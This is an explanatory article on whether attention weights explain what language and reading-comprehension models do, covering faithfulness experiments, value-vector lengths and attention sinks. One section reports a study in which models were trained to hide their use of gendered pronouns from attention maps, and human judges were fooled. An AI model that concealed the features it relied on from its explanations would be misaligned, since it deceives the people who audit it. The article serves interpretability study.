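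Two experiments did measure understanding, by asking people to predict what a model would do. Both used models that answer questions about images. In the study by Ray and colleagues, people guessed whether the model would be right, and succeeded 57.18% of the time without attention maps and 56.87% with them. They tended to expect a correct answer when the map highlighted the relevant part of the picture. That is a reasonable rule, but given the nearly equal correlations above, it doesn't help predict whether the model is right. Adding a second map of regions where the model was prone to error did help.

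In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) gave 280 people 100 pictures each and asked some of them to predict the model's exact answer. These participants were right 21% of the time without practice and 51% after 50 practice rounds in which they saw the model's real answers. Attention maps made no significant difference, with or without the practice. The researchers admit that when they tried the task themselves, they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

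### Nine examples, a pair and a prediction

Suppose a paper shows nine maps and all nine have the same pattern. What we can infer about how common the pattern is depends almost entirely on how the researchers picked the maps. If they drew nine questions at random, and the pattern occurs in a proportion p of all questions, the chance that all nine show it is p⁹.

| True frequency of the pattern | Chance that nine random examples all show it |
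|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 4% |
| 80% | 13% |
| 90% | 39% |

If nine randomly chosen examples all show the same pattern, we can rule out, at the usual 5% level, that it appears in fewer than about 72% of questions. The pattern could still be absent from more than a quarter of questions. Ruling out frequencies below 90% takes about 30 examples, all agreeing, and ruling out those below 99% takes about 300.

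If the nine maps were instead chosen as good illustrations after a search of the 2,500 CBT-NE test questions, the pattern could occur in anywhere from nine of those questions (0.36%) to all of them. A tenth hand-picked map would raise the minimum only to 0.4%.

Researchers who sample heatmaps at random also need a measurement, because nobody can judge 300 heatmaps consistently by eye. Escouflaire and colleagues read some of their relevance maps closely and also ranked the highest-scoring tokens over all 1,000 newspaper articles, which lets them say that their classifier responds to signs of reported speech in news and to first-person pronouns in opinion pieces.

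A minimal pair can show what a single edit changes. The garden sentences share a premise, and John's sentence differs from Mary's by one name, so any change in the map must result from that edit. The pair can also show that the map stays the same when the verdict changes, which a single map cannot. But a pair is no better evidence than a single map of how often a pattern occurs. And as with the spelling corrections, a difference in attention may only accompany the change that matters.

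The strongest design is to write the prediction down before drawing the maps. Leavitt and Morcos ask for hypotheses that could turn out false, with a clear statement of what result would show that they are. For the claim that the GA Reader combines clues, one could predict that the candidate it chooses will give its highest weight to a different question word in layer 2 than in layer 1, and that chosen candidates will do this more often than rejected ones. If rejected candidates do it just as often, the switch between layers is unrelated to which candidate the model chooses.

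A second comparison is with an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis, which did not correct for the number of tests, found regions that seemed to respond to emotion. The paper reports similar results for a BERT with random weights, some of whose activations correlated with whether film reviews were positive. It recommends also running every analysis on a randomised version of the model. For attention maps this takes little compute, and there is reason to do it because *LLMs Explain't* (2026) reports maps that kept their linguistic structure when the inputs were disturbed.

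Even a successful prediction doesn't establish that a head's label is correct. Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets, using data that fitted two rules equally well. A model could check that the brackets were properly nested or just check that there were equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. In some models, certain heads attended to exactly the positions where nesting breaks down, or to exactly the other positions. Models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on new strings where the two rules disagree, so the attention pattern predicted behaviour the researchers had not yet seen.

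When the researchers replaced all attention with an even spread, models with one type of these heads got worse at the nesting rule, but models with the other type got better. The second type had been interfering with the rule it seemed to carry out, so it would be misleading to call all these heads nesting detectors, even though the name seems natural. A quarter of the heads of the second type also switched to the opposite positions on the new strings.

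## Does a high weight mean that the word mattered to the answer?

Often it does, but the weight is a poor guide to how much the word mattered. Several research groups tested this in 2019, and their conclusions disagree less than they seem to. Most of their experiments used text classifiers, and the few on question answering had mixed results.

### Weights compared with other measures of importance

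Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, built a simple recurrent reader with one attention layer. Like the Attentive Reader, it bases its answer on a weighted sum of the document's hidden states. It answered 64% of CNN questions correctly. They also trained it on eight classification datasets and on three tasks from bAbI, a set of short artificial stories. The answers in those tasks depend on one, two or three sentences.

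If attention weights show importance, they should agree with other ways of measuring it. Jain and Wallace compared them with two other measures. Leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when a word is deleted. The gradient measures the rate at which the output changes with the word's input vector, with the attention weights held fixed. They compared each measure's ranking of the words with the attention ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

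| Task | Weights and gradient | Weights and leave-one-out | Weights and gradient, without a recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| bAbI, one sentence | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| bAbI, two sentences | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.68 |
| bAbI, three sentences | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

A τ of 0.24 means that if we pick two words from a CNN document at random, the two rankings agree about 62% of the time on which matters more. On the two-sentence bAbI task they agree about half the time, as unrelated rankings would.

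The last column is for a model with no recurrent network, which gives each word a vector that doesn't depend on context. Agreement is much higher for this model, so the recurrent network probably causes much of the disagreement. But the model without it is markedly worse at answering questions.

Kendall's τ has a weakness here, because most of the words in a CNN document are irrelevant and their order counts as much as the order of the words that matter. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but reply that such noise should also reduce the agreement between the gradient and leave-one-out, which on average agree with each other better than either does with attention, by 0.2 or more. The reply is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the measures agree on the top five words, which are the ones people notice in a map.

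### Changing the weights without changing the answer

Jain and Wallace also tested whether the output would change if the model attended to other words. They kept the hidden states fixed, shuffled the weights among the words 100 times, and took the median change in the output. For one negative film review, the map suggests that "waste" was largely responsible for the verdict, but the median change in probability was only 0.006. They found many texts like this, including some where a single word had most of the weight.

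The CNN questions were an exception. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, a reply to Jain and Wallace, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) point out that randomly shuffling the attention weights often changes the model's output on this dataset. This makes sense, since the model has to pick one name out of many, and a shuffle usually moves the weight away from the places where that name occurs.

In a third experiment, Jain and Wallace searched for "adversarial" weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but leave the output almost unchanged. For question answering, they allowed the output probabilities to shift by at most 0.05 in total. They often found weights that were nearly as far from the originals as possible.

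Wiegreffe and Pinter explain that different weights producing the same output are easy to find in a two-class classifier, because its output depends on a single number. Suppose three words would contribute 3, 1 and 2 to that number if each had all the weight. Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give a total of 2, and so do weights of 0, 0 and 1. The average film review in the experiment has 179 words, so a huge number of combinations can give the same total.

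One of the printed question-answering examples gives the story "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden" and asks "Where is Sandra?" The adversarial weights changed the output by 0.003. Wiegreffe and Pinter note that in these examples the new weights select another token of the right type, which here would be the other "garden". A map highlighting John's garden would misrepresent how to solve the problem but would still highlight the correct answer.

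The last layer of the GA Reader adds up the weights on all of a candidate's mentions. Moving weight from one mention of "Lamborghini" to another therefore cannot change the answer, but moving enough of it to the speedway must. It is less clear whether a high weight in the early layers means that the word mattered. Jain and Wallace did not test readers with several layers of attention, or models such as DGR that attend in both directions.

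### Removing the most heavily weighted items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding standard. They asked whether the weights identify the hidden states that matter most to the model's decision, regardless of which words those states contain information about. In models that sorted texts into five or ten classes, they set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

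Some of the models attended to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer. Removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the decision in only about 9 to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset. Removing a random sentence changed it even less often, so the weights carried some information.

Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of attention weight until the decision changed. This took fewer removals than a random order, but often more than an order based on the gradient of the decision with respect to the weights. In every model that gave words context, the texts where the gradient order took fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1. In some models that attended to individual words, Serrano and Smith had to remove a large share of the text before the decision changed.

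A little algebra shows how a high weight can have a small effect. Write h̄ for the weighted sum of the hidden states. Removing item j and rescaling the other weights changes that sum by

αⱼ / (1 − αⱼ) × (h̄ − hⱼ)

The change from removing a hidden state hⱼ depends on both its weight αⱼ and its distance from the weighted sum h̄. A recurrent network spreads information across the text, so its hidden states can become similar. If hⱼ is close to h̄, removing it changes little even when its weight is large. This fits Serrano and Smith's finding that in models that encoded words without context, the decision changed after far fewer removals, and ranking words by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better.

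Redundancy can also make an important item look unimportant. If three sentences in a question are obviously about sport, removing any one of them leaves the other two. A high weight can also belong to evidence for the wrong answer. In the earlier GA Reader example, the largest weight, 0.25, was on the speedway, and removing it would only increase Lamborghini's lead.

### Weights that a trained model could produce

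Wiegreffe and Pinter object to the adversarial weights mainly because no trained model produced them. A model learns its attention layer together with its other layers, so replacing the weights for one text at a time breaks a connection that the original explanation relied on. They tested this only on two-class classifiers and left question answering to future work.

They first checked whether the models needed attention at all. On two news datasets, making all the weights equal lowered the F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) by less than 0.01. They dropped these datasets because shuffling weights that a model barely needs reveals little about attention in general.

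For the other datasets, they also built a simpler model that processes each word without its context. They gave it fixed attention weights from different sources and trained the rest.

| F1 score | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent model, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
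| Simple model, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, recurrent model's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple model, adversarial weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple model did better with the recurrent model's weights than with weights it learned itself. This is good evidence that the recurrent model's weights tend to mark words that are informative for the task. It is weaker evidence about how the recurrent model reached a decision, since that model may get the same information from other hidden states.

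The adversarial weights in the last row came from a complete model, which Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to match the original's outputs while attending as differently as possible. One version for film reviews scored 0.906, as good as the original, although its attention weights were at an average distance of 0.41 from the original's, on a scale that ends at 0.69. Jain and Wallace's search, which treated each text separately, had reached greater distances for a similar change in outputs, so it exaggerated how freely the weights can vary. The adversarial weights were also little help to the simple model, except on the anaemia data.

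They also trained eight copies of the original model from different random starts. For film sentences, the copies attended to much the same words. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied a lot between copies, even though nobody had tried to make them differ. This makes the adversarial weights for those patients less remarkable, but it is also a problem for anyone who wants to use a map to explain a diagnosis.

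Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that the correlation experiments are convincing, and they confirm that adversarial weights exist for some tasks. They say this should make researchers cautious about looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model's decision. But they argue that attention can still provide *an* explanation, and that a plausible one may be enough for some purposes.

### Hiding a word from the map

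In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, who include the GA Reader's lead author Bhuwan Dhingra, tested whether a model can use a word while giving it almost no attention. They added a penalty during training:

penalty = −λ log(1 − share of attention on the forbidden words)

If half the attention is on forbidden words, the penalty is 0.69λ. If the share is 1%, it is 0.01λ.

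One task was to label biographies as male or female. The labels depended entirely on the pronouns, so a model had to use them to get everything right. An ordinary recurrent model put 96.8% of its attention on the pronouns and reached 100% accuracy. When the model was trained with the penalty, the pronouns' share fell below a millionth of one per cent, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Even when the researchers set the pronouns' weights to zero, the model was right more than 99% of the time, because the recurrent network had passed the information to neighbouring hidden states.

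A model without a recurrent network cannot do this. It learned much longer vectors for the pronouns instead, so that even a tiny weight had an effect. When the researchers set the pronouns' weights to zero, accuracy fell to about 50%.

Pruthi and colleagues then showed three graduate students maps from models that relied partly on gender to predict whether a biography described a physician or a surgeon. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary maps, and none when they saw the manipulated ones. They trusted the manipulated maps almost as much as the ordinary ones (2.67 against 3.00 on a four-point scale).

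These models were trained to hide their use of certain words, so the results do not show that ordinary readers behave this way. The hiding also failed in one test, where the words that mattered made up nearly half the text and the recurrent model's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61%. But every recurrent reader can pass information between words in the same way, so a pale cell in the Geithner map is not evidence that the model ignored the word.

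### Three disputed assumptions

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what an explanation has to do. Jain and Wallace assume that it should be unique or nearly unique. On that assumption, the original weights do not explain an output if very different weights give the same one. Wiegreffe and Pinter reject this requirement for explanations that only have to be plausible. They accept it for the stricter purpose of identifying which inputs were responsible for the output, as long as the alternative weights come from a properly trained model.

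Both papers also assume that gradients and leave-one-out are a fair standard, although Jain and Wallace warn that neither is the ground truth. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate, describe work by Neely and colleagues that challenges this. Neely and colleagues compared attention with five other explanation methods, on tasks that included question answering, and found only slight agreement among any of them. If the methods disagree with one another, disagreement with attention cannot show that attention is the one at fault. (Jain and Wallace's two measures did agree with each other somewhat better, so their result does not disappear.)

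The third assumption is that a recurrent network's hidden state still represents the word at its position. Labelling a row "Lamborghini" relies on this. Serrano and Smith avoid the assumption by testing hidden states directly, and the pronoun experiment shows that it can fail completely. This is probably the most serious problem for maps, because a weight can accurately reflect how much the hidden state mattered and still mislead us about the word.

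Some researchers have tried to train models so that a high weight does mean the word mattered. According to Bibal and colleagues, Mohankumar and colleagues changed the training of a recurrent model to make its hidden states less alike, and its attention weights then gave more faithful and more plausible explanations. Based on the formula for removing an item, one possible reason is that a high weight can have more effect when the hidden states differ more.

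### One text or two

The answer also seems to depend on the task. According to Bibal and colleagues, Vashishth and colleagues found that when a model reads a single text, as in sentiment classification, its attention acts much like a gate and the weights do not explain its reasoning. Altering the weights reduces performance significantly more when the task involves a second text, as in translation or sentence comparison.

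A reader model takes two texts, the question and the document, and the CNN shuffling result fits this pattern. But when Mohankumar and colleagues shuffled the attention weights of ordinary recurrent models on several tasks, including question answering, the outputs changed little. So the claim that attention explains answers but not classifications is too simple.

### What the weights leave out

By 2024 the argument had rested mainly on experiments. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out mathematically how attention relates to other explanations in a transformer classifier with one layer. For a single head, let w be the weights of the output layer and vₜ the value vector of word t. Then gₜ = w · vₜ is what the word would contribute to the class score if it had all the attention, and ḡ is the average of these contributions, weighted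 by attention. The gradient with respect to the word's input vector is

αₜWᵥᵀw + αₜ(gₜ − ḡ)Wₖᵀq / √d

where Wᵥ and Wₖ are the matrices that produce values and keys, q is the query, and d is the number of components in a query or key. Both terms contain the attention weight αₜ, so weights and gradients will often be correlated. But both also depend on w, which a map of the weights leaves out. The second term contains the same αₜ(gₜ − ḡ) that determines attention saliency.

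They also analysed LIME, a method that replaces random sets of words with a marker for an unknown word and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. For long texts, LIME's number for word t is roughly proportional to

αₜgₜ − αₜ′gₜ′

where the primes refer to the marker in the word's place. If gₜ is 0, the word's attention weight drops out of the result however high it is. If gₜ is negative, a higher weight lowers the class score. A map of the weights shows neither effect.

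The paper illustrates the point with the sentence "attention based explanations are popular but questionable". The model's attention weights, used as the explanation, ranked "popular" as the most important word. Neither the gradient methods nor LIME ranked it first, and LIME marked "questionable" as evidence for a negative verdict. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that such methods reveal more than the weights do, although their proofs cover only a single layer without residual connections.

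Some recent work combines attention weights with gradients. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, accept that attention weights do not directly determine a model's output. They multiply each weight by its gradient, set negative gradients to zero, and average over heads and layers. They then divide the credit among the words using Shapley values, a game-theory method for sharing a group's payoff among its members.

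In the simplest version, the value of a group of words is the sum of its members' numbers. Each word's Shapley value is therefore its own number, so the Shapley calculation changes nothing and the useful correction comes from the gradient. The gradient also shows evidence against an answer, but setting negative gradients to zero removes it.

In *CVTA* (2026), Joshi and Hauskrecht apply attention to irregular measurements such as those from intensive-care patients. Their model represents each variable separately before attention combines them, so a weight on heart rate applies to the heart-rate reading itself. This avoids much of the trouble with recurrent readers, but the design is hard to copy for text because words depend on their context. They also report tests that erase attention to check whether their explanations are faithful.

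### Using attention to find useful passages

The best evidence in favour of attention comes from systems that use it to choose between whole passages. In *Distilling Knowledge from Reader to Retriever for Question Answering*, Izacard and Grave (2020) studied a transformer that encodes each passage separately with the question, then writes an answer using all of them. They scored each passage by averaging the attention scores its tokens receive from the first answer position, over all heads and layers.

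With 100 passages from a standard search system, the reader got 48.2% of answers exactly right. It got 42.9% with only the search system's top ten passages, and 46.8% with the ten that had the highest attention scores. The comparison slightly favours the attention scores, because the reader had to process all 100 passages to produce them. Even so, discarding the 90 passages with the lowest scores lowered the reader's accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, which suggests that those passages mattered little.

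This method avoids two problems with word-level maps. The passages cannot exchange information before the reader attends to them, so a hidden state draws on no other passage, though it may mix information from several words. Izacard and Grave use raw scores, but each head compares all the passages from the same position, so adding a constant to every score in that comparison would not change the passages' ranking.

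They then used the scores to train a retriever, a faster model that searches a large collection for passages to give the reader, to rank passages as the reader did. They trained the next reader on the passages this retriever found, and repeated the process. On real web-search questions, the top 20 passages from an initial keyword search contained the answer 59.3% of the time. This rose to 76.4% after one round of training and 80.4% after two. When they started instead with a version of BERT that had no training for search, it rose from 4.8% to 67.8% in three rounds. Such gains would be very unlikely if attention were unrelated to which passages were useful.

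*Scaling Down, LiTting Up* (2023) extends the idea by using a reader's attention to re-rank search results directly, and *Unveiling the Magic* (2024) adapts the training method to language models without a separate encoder.

Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024), in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*, ranked documents with language models that had no special training for the task. They put the documents before the question and added up the attention each document token received from the question's tokens, over all heads and layers. The raw totals were not good enough for ranking, because much of the attention went to punctuation and other tokens with little meaning.

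The method corrects for this by running the model again with "N/A" in place of the question and subtracting the second set of totals from the first. Suppose a comma receives 0.060 with the real question and 0.062 with "N/A", while "Lamborghini" receives 0.020 and 0.005. With the real question, the comma gets three times as much attention as "Lamborghini", but after the subtraction it has −0.002 and "Lamborghini" has 0.015. The method also discards tokens with unusually negative results before adding up each document's total. Placing the documents in reverse order of their original ranking worked better, probably because the models favour some positions.

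With the small language model Llama 3.1 8B, this method scored 60.4 out of 100 for the quality of its top ten results, averaged over all searches. The same model scored 52.0 when asked to write out a ranking, but most of the method's lead came from a few large datasets. When each dataset counted equally, the scores were 49.1 and 48.6, and the written rankings were better on several datasets.

These scores measure whether attention finds documents that people consider relevant, so they do not directly test what the model used to answer. But the correction would be easy to apply to an ordinary map by running the reader with an empty question and subtracting the result. This would remove the attention a word receives regardless of the question, so a cell that stays dark would at least show a response to this particular question.

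## Why are maps of later layers harder to read?

The row and column labels on an attention map name the words that went into the model. In the first layer of a transformer these labels are accurate, because each position holds only its own word and a code for its place in the text. From the second layer on, each position holds a mixture of words, and the map doesn't show what is in it. The map also leaves out the length of the vector that each weight multiplies. In most current language models, much of the weight in later layers goes to the first token, whatever the text is about.

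### What a position holds after one layer

Take a text of two words, and ignore everything in the transformer except attention. The weights are invented.

| Attention from | To position 1 | To position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, position 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Layer 1, position 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Layer 2, position 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In the layer 2 map, position 1 appears to draw almost entirely on word 2. But position 2 got 80% of its content from word 1 in the layer before. Word 1 can reach position 1 of layer 2 through either position, and the two routes add up to

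0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.81

So 81% traces back to word 1 and only 19% to word 2, nearly the opposite of what the labels suggest.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured this kind of mixing in BERT-Base, using 408 short texts averaging 58 tokens. They calculated how sensitive each hidden state was to each input token, as a share of its total sensitivity to all of them. The median share for a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. That token was usually still the largest contributor, but in the last two layers another token contributed more at 30% of positions.

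The labels are still of some use, though. Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear function to turn each hidden state back into a word vector, then looked for the closest match among the tokens of the same text. Even in the last layer, this method found the right token 93% of the time. A hidden state can evidently keep a recognisable trace of its own word even when most of its content comes from elsewhere. When a later layer attends to the position labelled "Lamborghini", it may be using that trace or any of the other content stored there.

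Estimates of the amount of mixing depend heavily on the method. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, split each attention block's output in BERT-Base into a vector from the token itself and a vector from all the other tokens. The other tokens' vector averaged only 18.8% of the two vectors' combined length, because the residual connection carries so much of the token's old vector forward. The estimate from attention weights alone would have been 97.1%.

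The 18.8% share for the context is much lower than the 69.4% that Brunner and colleagues' figures imply after one layer, probably in part because they measure each of the other tokens' contributions separately and then add up the sizes. Kobayashi and colleagues add the vectors first, so opposing contributions cancel. If the 57 other tokens in an average text share the 69.4% equally, at about 1.2% each, and their vectors point in unrelated directions, the sum of those vectors is only about √57 times as long as one of them, or 9.2%. Combined with the token's own 30.6%, this makes the context's share 23% of the total, which is close to the lower estimate.

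Abdelhalim and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion in *LLMs Explain't*. They shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the attention scores or swapped positions, and the maps still looked linguistically structured. If a map looks equally orderly when the words are in the wrong places, that order isn't evidence that the model has related those words to each other. But they don't say how many maps they compared or how they judged structure. They also report, without giving a figure, that the hidden states' similarity to the original word vectors dropped "substantially" by the middle layers.

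That drop is also weaker evidence than it sounds. In the BERT experiment, direct comparison with the original word vectors began to fail after layer 4 as well, but the learned function still recovered most of the tokens. Some structure would survive any scrambling, because a head that attends mainly to the neighbouring position produces the same diagonal line whatever the words are.

### Large weights on short vectors

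To take the value vectors into account, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed plotting the length of each weighted vector instead of the weight alone:

outputᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), over all positions j

f(x) = (xWᵥ + bᵥ)Wₒ

contribution of j to i = ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖

Here xⱼ is the hidden state at position j. Wᵥ and bᵥ turn it into a value vector, Wₒ is this head's part of the matrix that combines the heads, and the double bars stand for length. Suppose a full stop has a weight of 0.6 and a transformed vector of length 0.5, while "Lamborghini" has a weight of 0.2 and a transformed vector of length 4. Multiplying weight by length gives contributions of 0.3 and 0.8, so "Lamborghini" contributes more than twice as much as the full stop despite having a third of its weight.

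In BERT-Base, this makes the most difference for the tokens that stand out on ordinary maps. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 passages from Wikipedia through the model. Commas, full stops and the markers that BERT's tokeniser adds at the start of a text and between its parts had very large weights but contributed little. For the separator marker, larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors (rank correlation −0.69), so the two largely cancelled out. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was close to zero (−0.06).

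Common words also had shorter vectors than rare words. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with its vector length, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. BERT apparently reduces the influence of words like "the" through their vectors, which a map of the weights can't show.

Kobayashi and colleagues then turned to a German-to-English translation model, where people had marked which words correspond. Picking the German word with the highest weight gave an error rate of 29.8% in the best layer, and picking the one with the largest contribution gave 25.0%. (GIZA++, an older program built for matching words, had 21.0%.)

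The same experiment revealed a problem with row labels. When the model had just produced "a" and was about to produce "student", the early layers attended to "ein", German for "a", but the later layers attended to "Schüler", German for "student". An ordinary map labels that row "a" in every layer, although "student" would be a better label for the later layers. Something similar probably happens in other models that write from left to right, so the row for the last word of a prompt may reflect the answer more than that word.

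A long vector may not affect the answer either. Two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel, and a head can contribute a lot of information that the final prediction doesn't use. Plotting lengths corrects for one missing factor but still leaves out direction, which Lopardo and colleagues showed to be important.

### Different weights, same output

Brunner and colleagues proved a further limit on what we can infer from the weights. In BERT, each head's value vectors have 64 components. When a text has more than 64 tokens, some of the value vectors must be combinations of others, so a head can produce exactly the same output from different weights. For a text of n tokens, there are at least n − 65 independent ways to shift the weights that keep their sum at 1 and leave the output unchanged. For a 760-word document with a 25-word question, counting one token per word, there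 are at least 720 such ways.

They therefore suggest plotting "effective attention", which removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. It is usually identical to ordinary attention for texts of up to 64 tokens, and the two differ more as texts get longer. In BERT's middle layers, the peak on the separator marker disappears, which agrees with the result from vector lengths. Effective weights can be negative, so they need a different colour scale.

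Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to adversarial weights also applies here, because the model might never produce the alternative weights. Still, the result means that two maps of a long text may look different even though the head's output was the same.

### The bright first column

Because softmax weights always sum to 1, a head that links closing quotation marks to opening ones still has to put its weight somewhere in a text without quotations. A widely discussed explanation for attention sinks is that models learn to put this surplus weight on tokens that carry little information, according to *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In BERT, these tokens are mostly the added markers and punctuation. In LLaMA and similar language models, the first token receives the highest weight in 98% of heads.

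Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured the effect on 300 pieces of ordinary text, mathematics and code, each cut to 40 tokens. In layers 4 to 11 of the smallest GPT-2, tokens in the second half of a text gave the first token 56% of their attention on average, compared with about 3% if attention had been spread evenly.

A sink of this size makes the other weights hard to see on most colour scales. If a token can attend to 30 positions and gives the first one a weight of 0.56, the other 29 share 0.44, or about 0.015 each on average. When black marks the highest weight in the panel, a word with 0.05 is only 9% dark, even though its weight is more than three times that average. Row-centring the scores doesn't remove the sink's column, as Lee's map of a LLaMA head showed.

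The usual remedy is to leave out the first column and rescale the remaining weights in each row to sum to 1. The word with a weight of 0.05 then has a weight of 0.11. But the row now looks as if all the head's attention went to the text, when more than half went to the sink. A caption should therefore state how much weight the omitted column had.

### How a sink forms

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, traced the process through Llama 2. Because of the mask, the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is its own value vector. Every later token gets an average over several value vectors, and averaging makes vectors less variable. This difference sets off a chain of effects:

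1. In an early feed-forward network, a few neurons with unusually large weights respond strongly to the first token and hardly at all to the others.
2. These neurons write enormous values into a few components of the first token's vector. After normalisation, the largest component is about 263 times the average size.
3. The next layer computes the first token's key from this lopsided vector, so the key points in nearly the same direction whatever the token is.
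4. In many heads, the queries of most tokens line up with that direction, which gives the first token a high score in almost every row.

Attention on the first token starts low and jumps at around layer 2. In a test of the explanation, preventing a token at position 10 from attending to anything before it turned it into a new sink. Amplifying the variability of that token's attention output had the same effect, but just making its vector longer did not.

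Sinks arise differently in other models. In GPT-2, Ran-Milo and colleagues found that the sink depends on the code for the first position and on the query bias, a learned vector that the model adds to every query. Setting the query biases to zero lowered the first token's share from 56% to 25%, and giving the first token the second position's code lowered it to under 2%. Erasing the word left the share at 56%. The sink in GPT-2 therefore depends on position, and a dark cell in the first column gives no information about the word there. Many other models have no query biases and still develop sinks, so a correction that works for one model may fail for another.

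The layer at which a sink appears can also vary from one text to the next. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) defines a sink as formed once at least half of a layer's heads give the first token an average weight above 0.3, averaged over rows from the 17th token on. In one set of 50 prompts for Qwen3, a recent language model, this happened at layer 3 for ten prompts and at layer 7 for the other forty. A map of layer 5 would therefore show the bright column for those ten prompts but not for the rest. Someone comparing two such maps might mistake this for a difference in how the model understood the prompts.

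### Is a sink idle?

Researchers disagree about what attention to sinks does. One view is that it does almost nothing, because a sink's value vector is usually short. A head that attends to the sink therefore adds little to the hidden state and is in effect switched off. This fits well with BERT, where short value vectors offset large attention weights.

The other view is that sinks carry something useful to every token. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, studied a version of Qwen that processes video, sound and text. They argue that because nearly every token attends strongly to the sink, its value vector acts as a shared bias, adding a similar vector to every token's output. Removing heads with similarly high attention to the sink improved performance in some cases and reduced it in others, so these heads can't all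 be idle.

In another test, Yoo and colleagues set the largest component of the sink's key to zero. The sink largely vanished, and accuracy fell from 65.8% to 61.3% on one video benchmark and from 54.1% to 48.6% on another. They take this as a sign that the sink carries meaningful information. But removing an idle sink would also lower accuracy, because a head that can no longer attend to the first token attends to other tokens instead and brings in content it would otherwise have left out.

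Their best evidence for a shared signal is that turning the other tokens' head outputs towards the sink's value vector reduced those tokens' attention to the sink and improved accuracy, though the gains were all below one percentage point. The sink seems to be less useful to tokens that already have what it supplies.

Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) narrow the dispute in *BOS Summary* by pointing out that, in a model that reads from left to right, the first token's vectors can't depend on the rest of the text. If every text begins with the same marker, the marker's vectors are the same for every text, so the sink can't supply information about a particular document or question. A head that adds a constant vector has an effect, but it isn't drawing information from the text. On either view, a bright first column is not evidence that the first token bears on the answer.

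This doesn't hold for BERT, whose markers can attend to the whole text, or for modified models. Zhu and colleagues let the first token attend to the entire prompt in one layer. In one model, Qwen3-VL-8B, average accuracy on four image-and-text benchmarks rose from 77.3% to 78.6%. The sink also weakened, and some of its attention moved to words and image regions with actual content.

### Models without sinks

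Newer designs are meant to make the sink unnecessary. In gated attention, the model scales attention's output by a gate computed from the current input, so a head can be switched off without putting its weight on a sink. Su and colleagues report that such gates reduce sinks and improve performance. But the gate is another value that attention maps don't show. A row may look sharp and sensible even when its gate is close to zero and almost none of its output reaches the next layer.

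Li, Jiang and colleagues tried two other changes in models with 152 million parameters. The first replaced softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 without making the row sum to 1. This suppressed the sinks, but the model learned more slowly and ended with a higher prediction error than the standard version. The second kept softmax and rescaled each head's output to a standard size, so that attending to a short vector no longer made the output small. This also suppressed the sinks, and it lowered the average validation loss from 2.78 to 2.74. They have not yet tested the rescaling on models with billions of parameters.

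### Tracing attention back to the words

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to work out how much each input word contributes to a later layer. The simpler one, attention rollout, multiplies the layers' weights as in the two-word example, but first allows for the residual connection. It assumes that half of each new vector comes from attention and half from the old vector:

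A = 0.5W + 0.5I

W is the layer's attention matrix, averaged over its heads, and I is the identity matrix, in which every token attends only to itself. The example's weights become:

| Attention from | To position 1 | To position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, position 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Layer 1, position 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Layer 2, position 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

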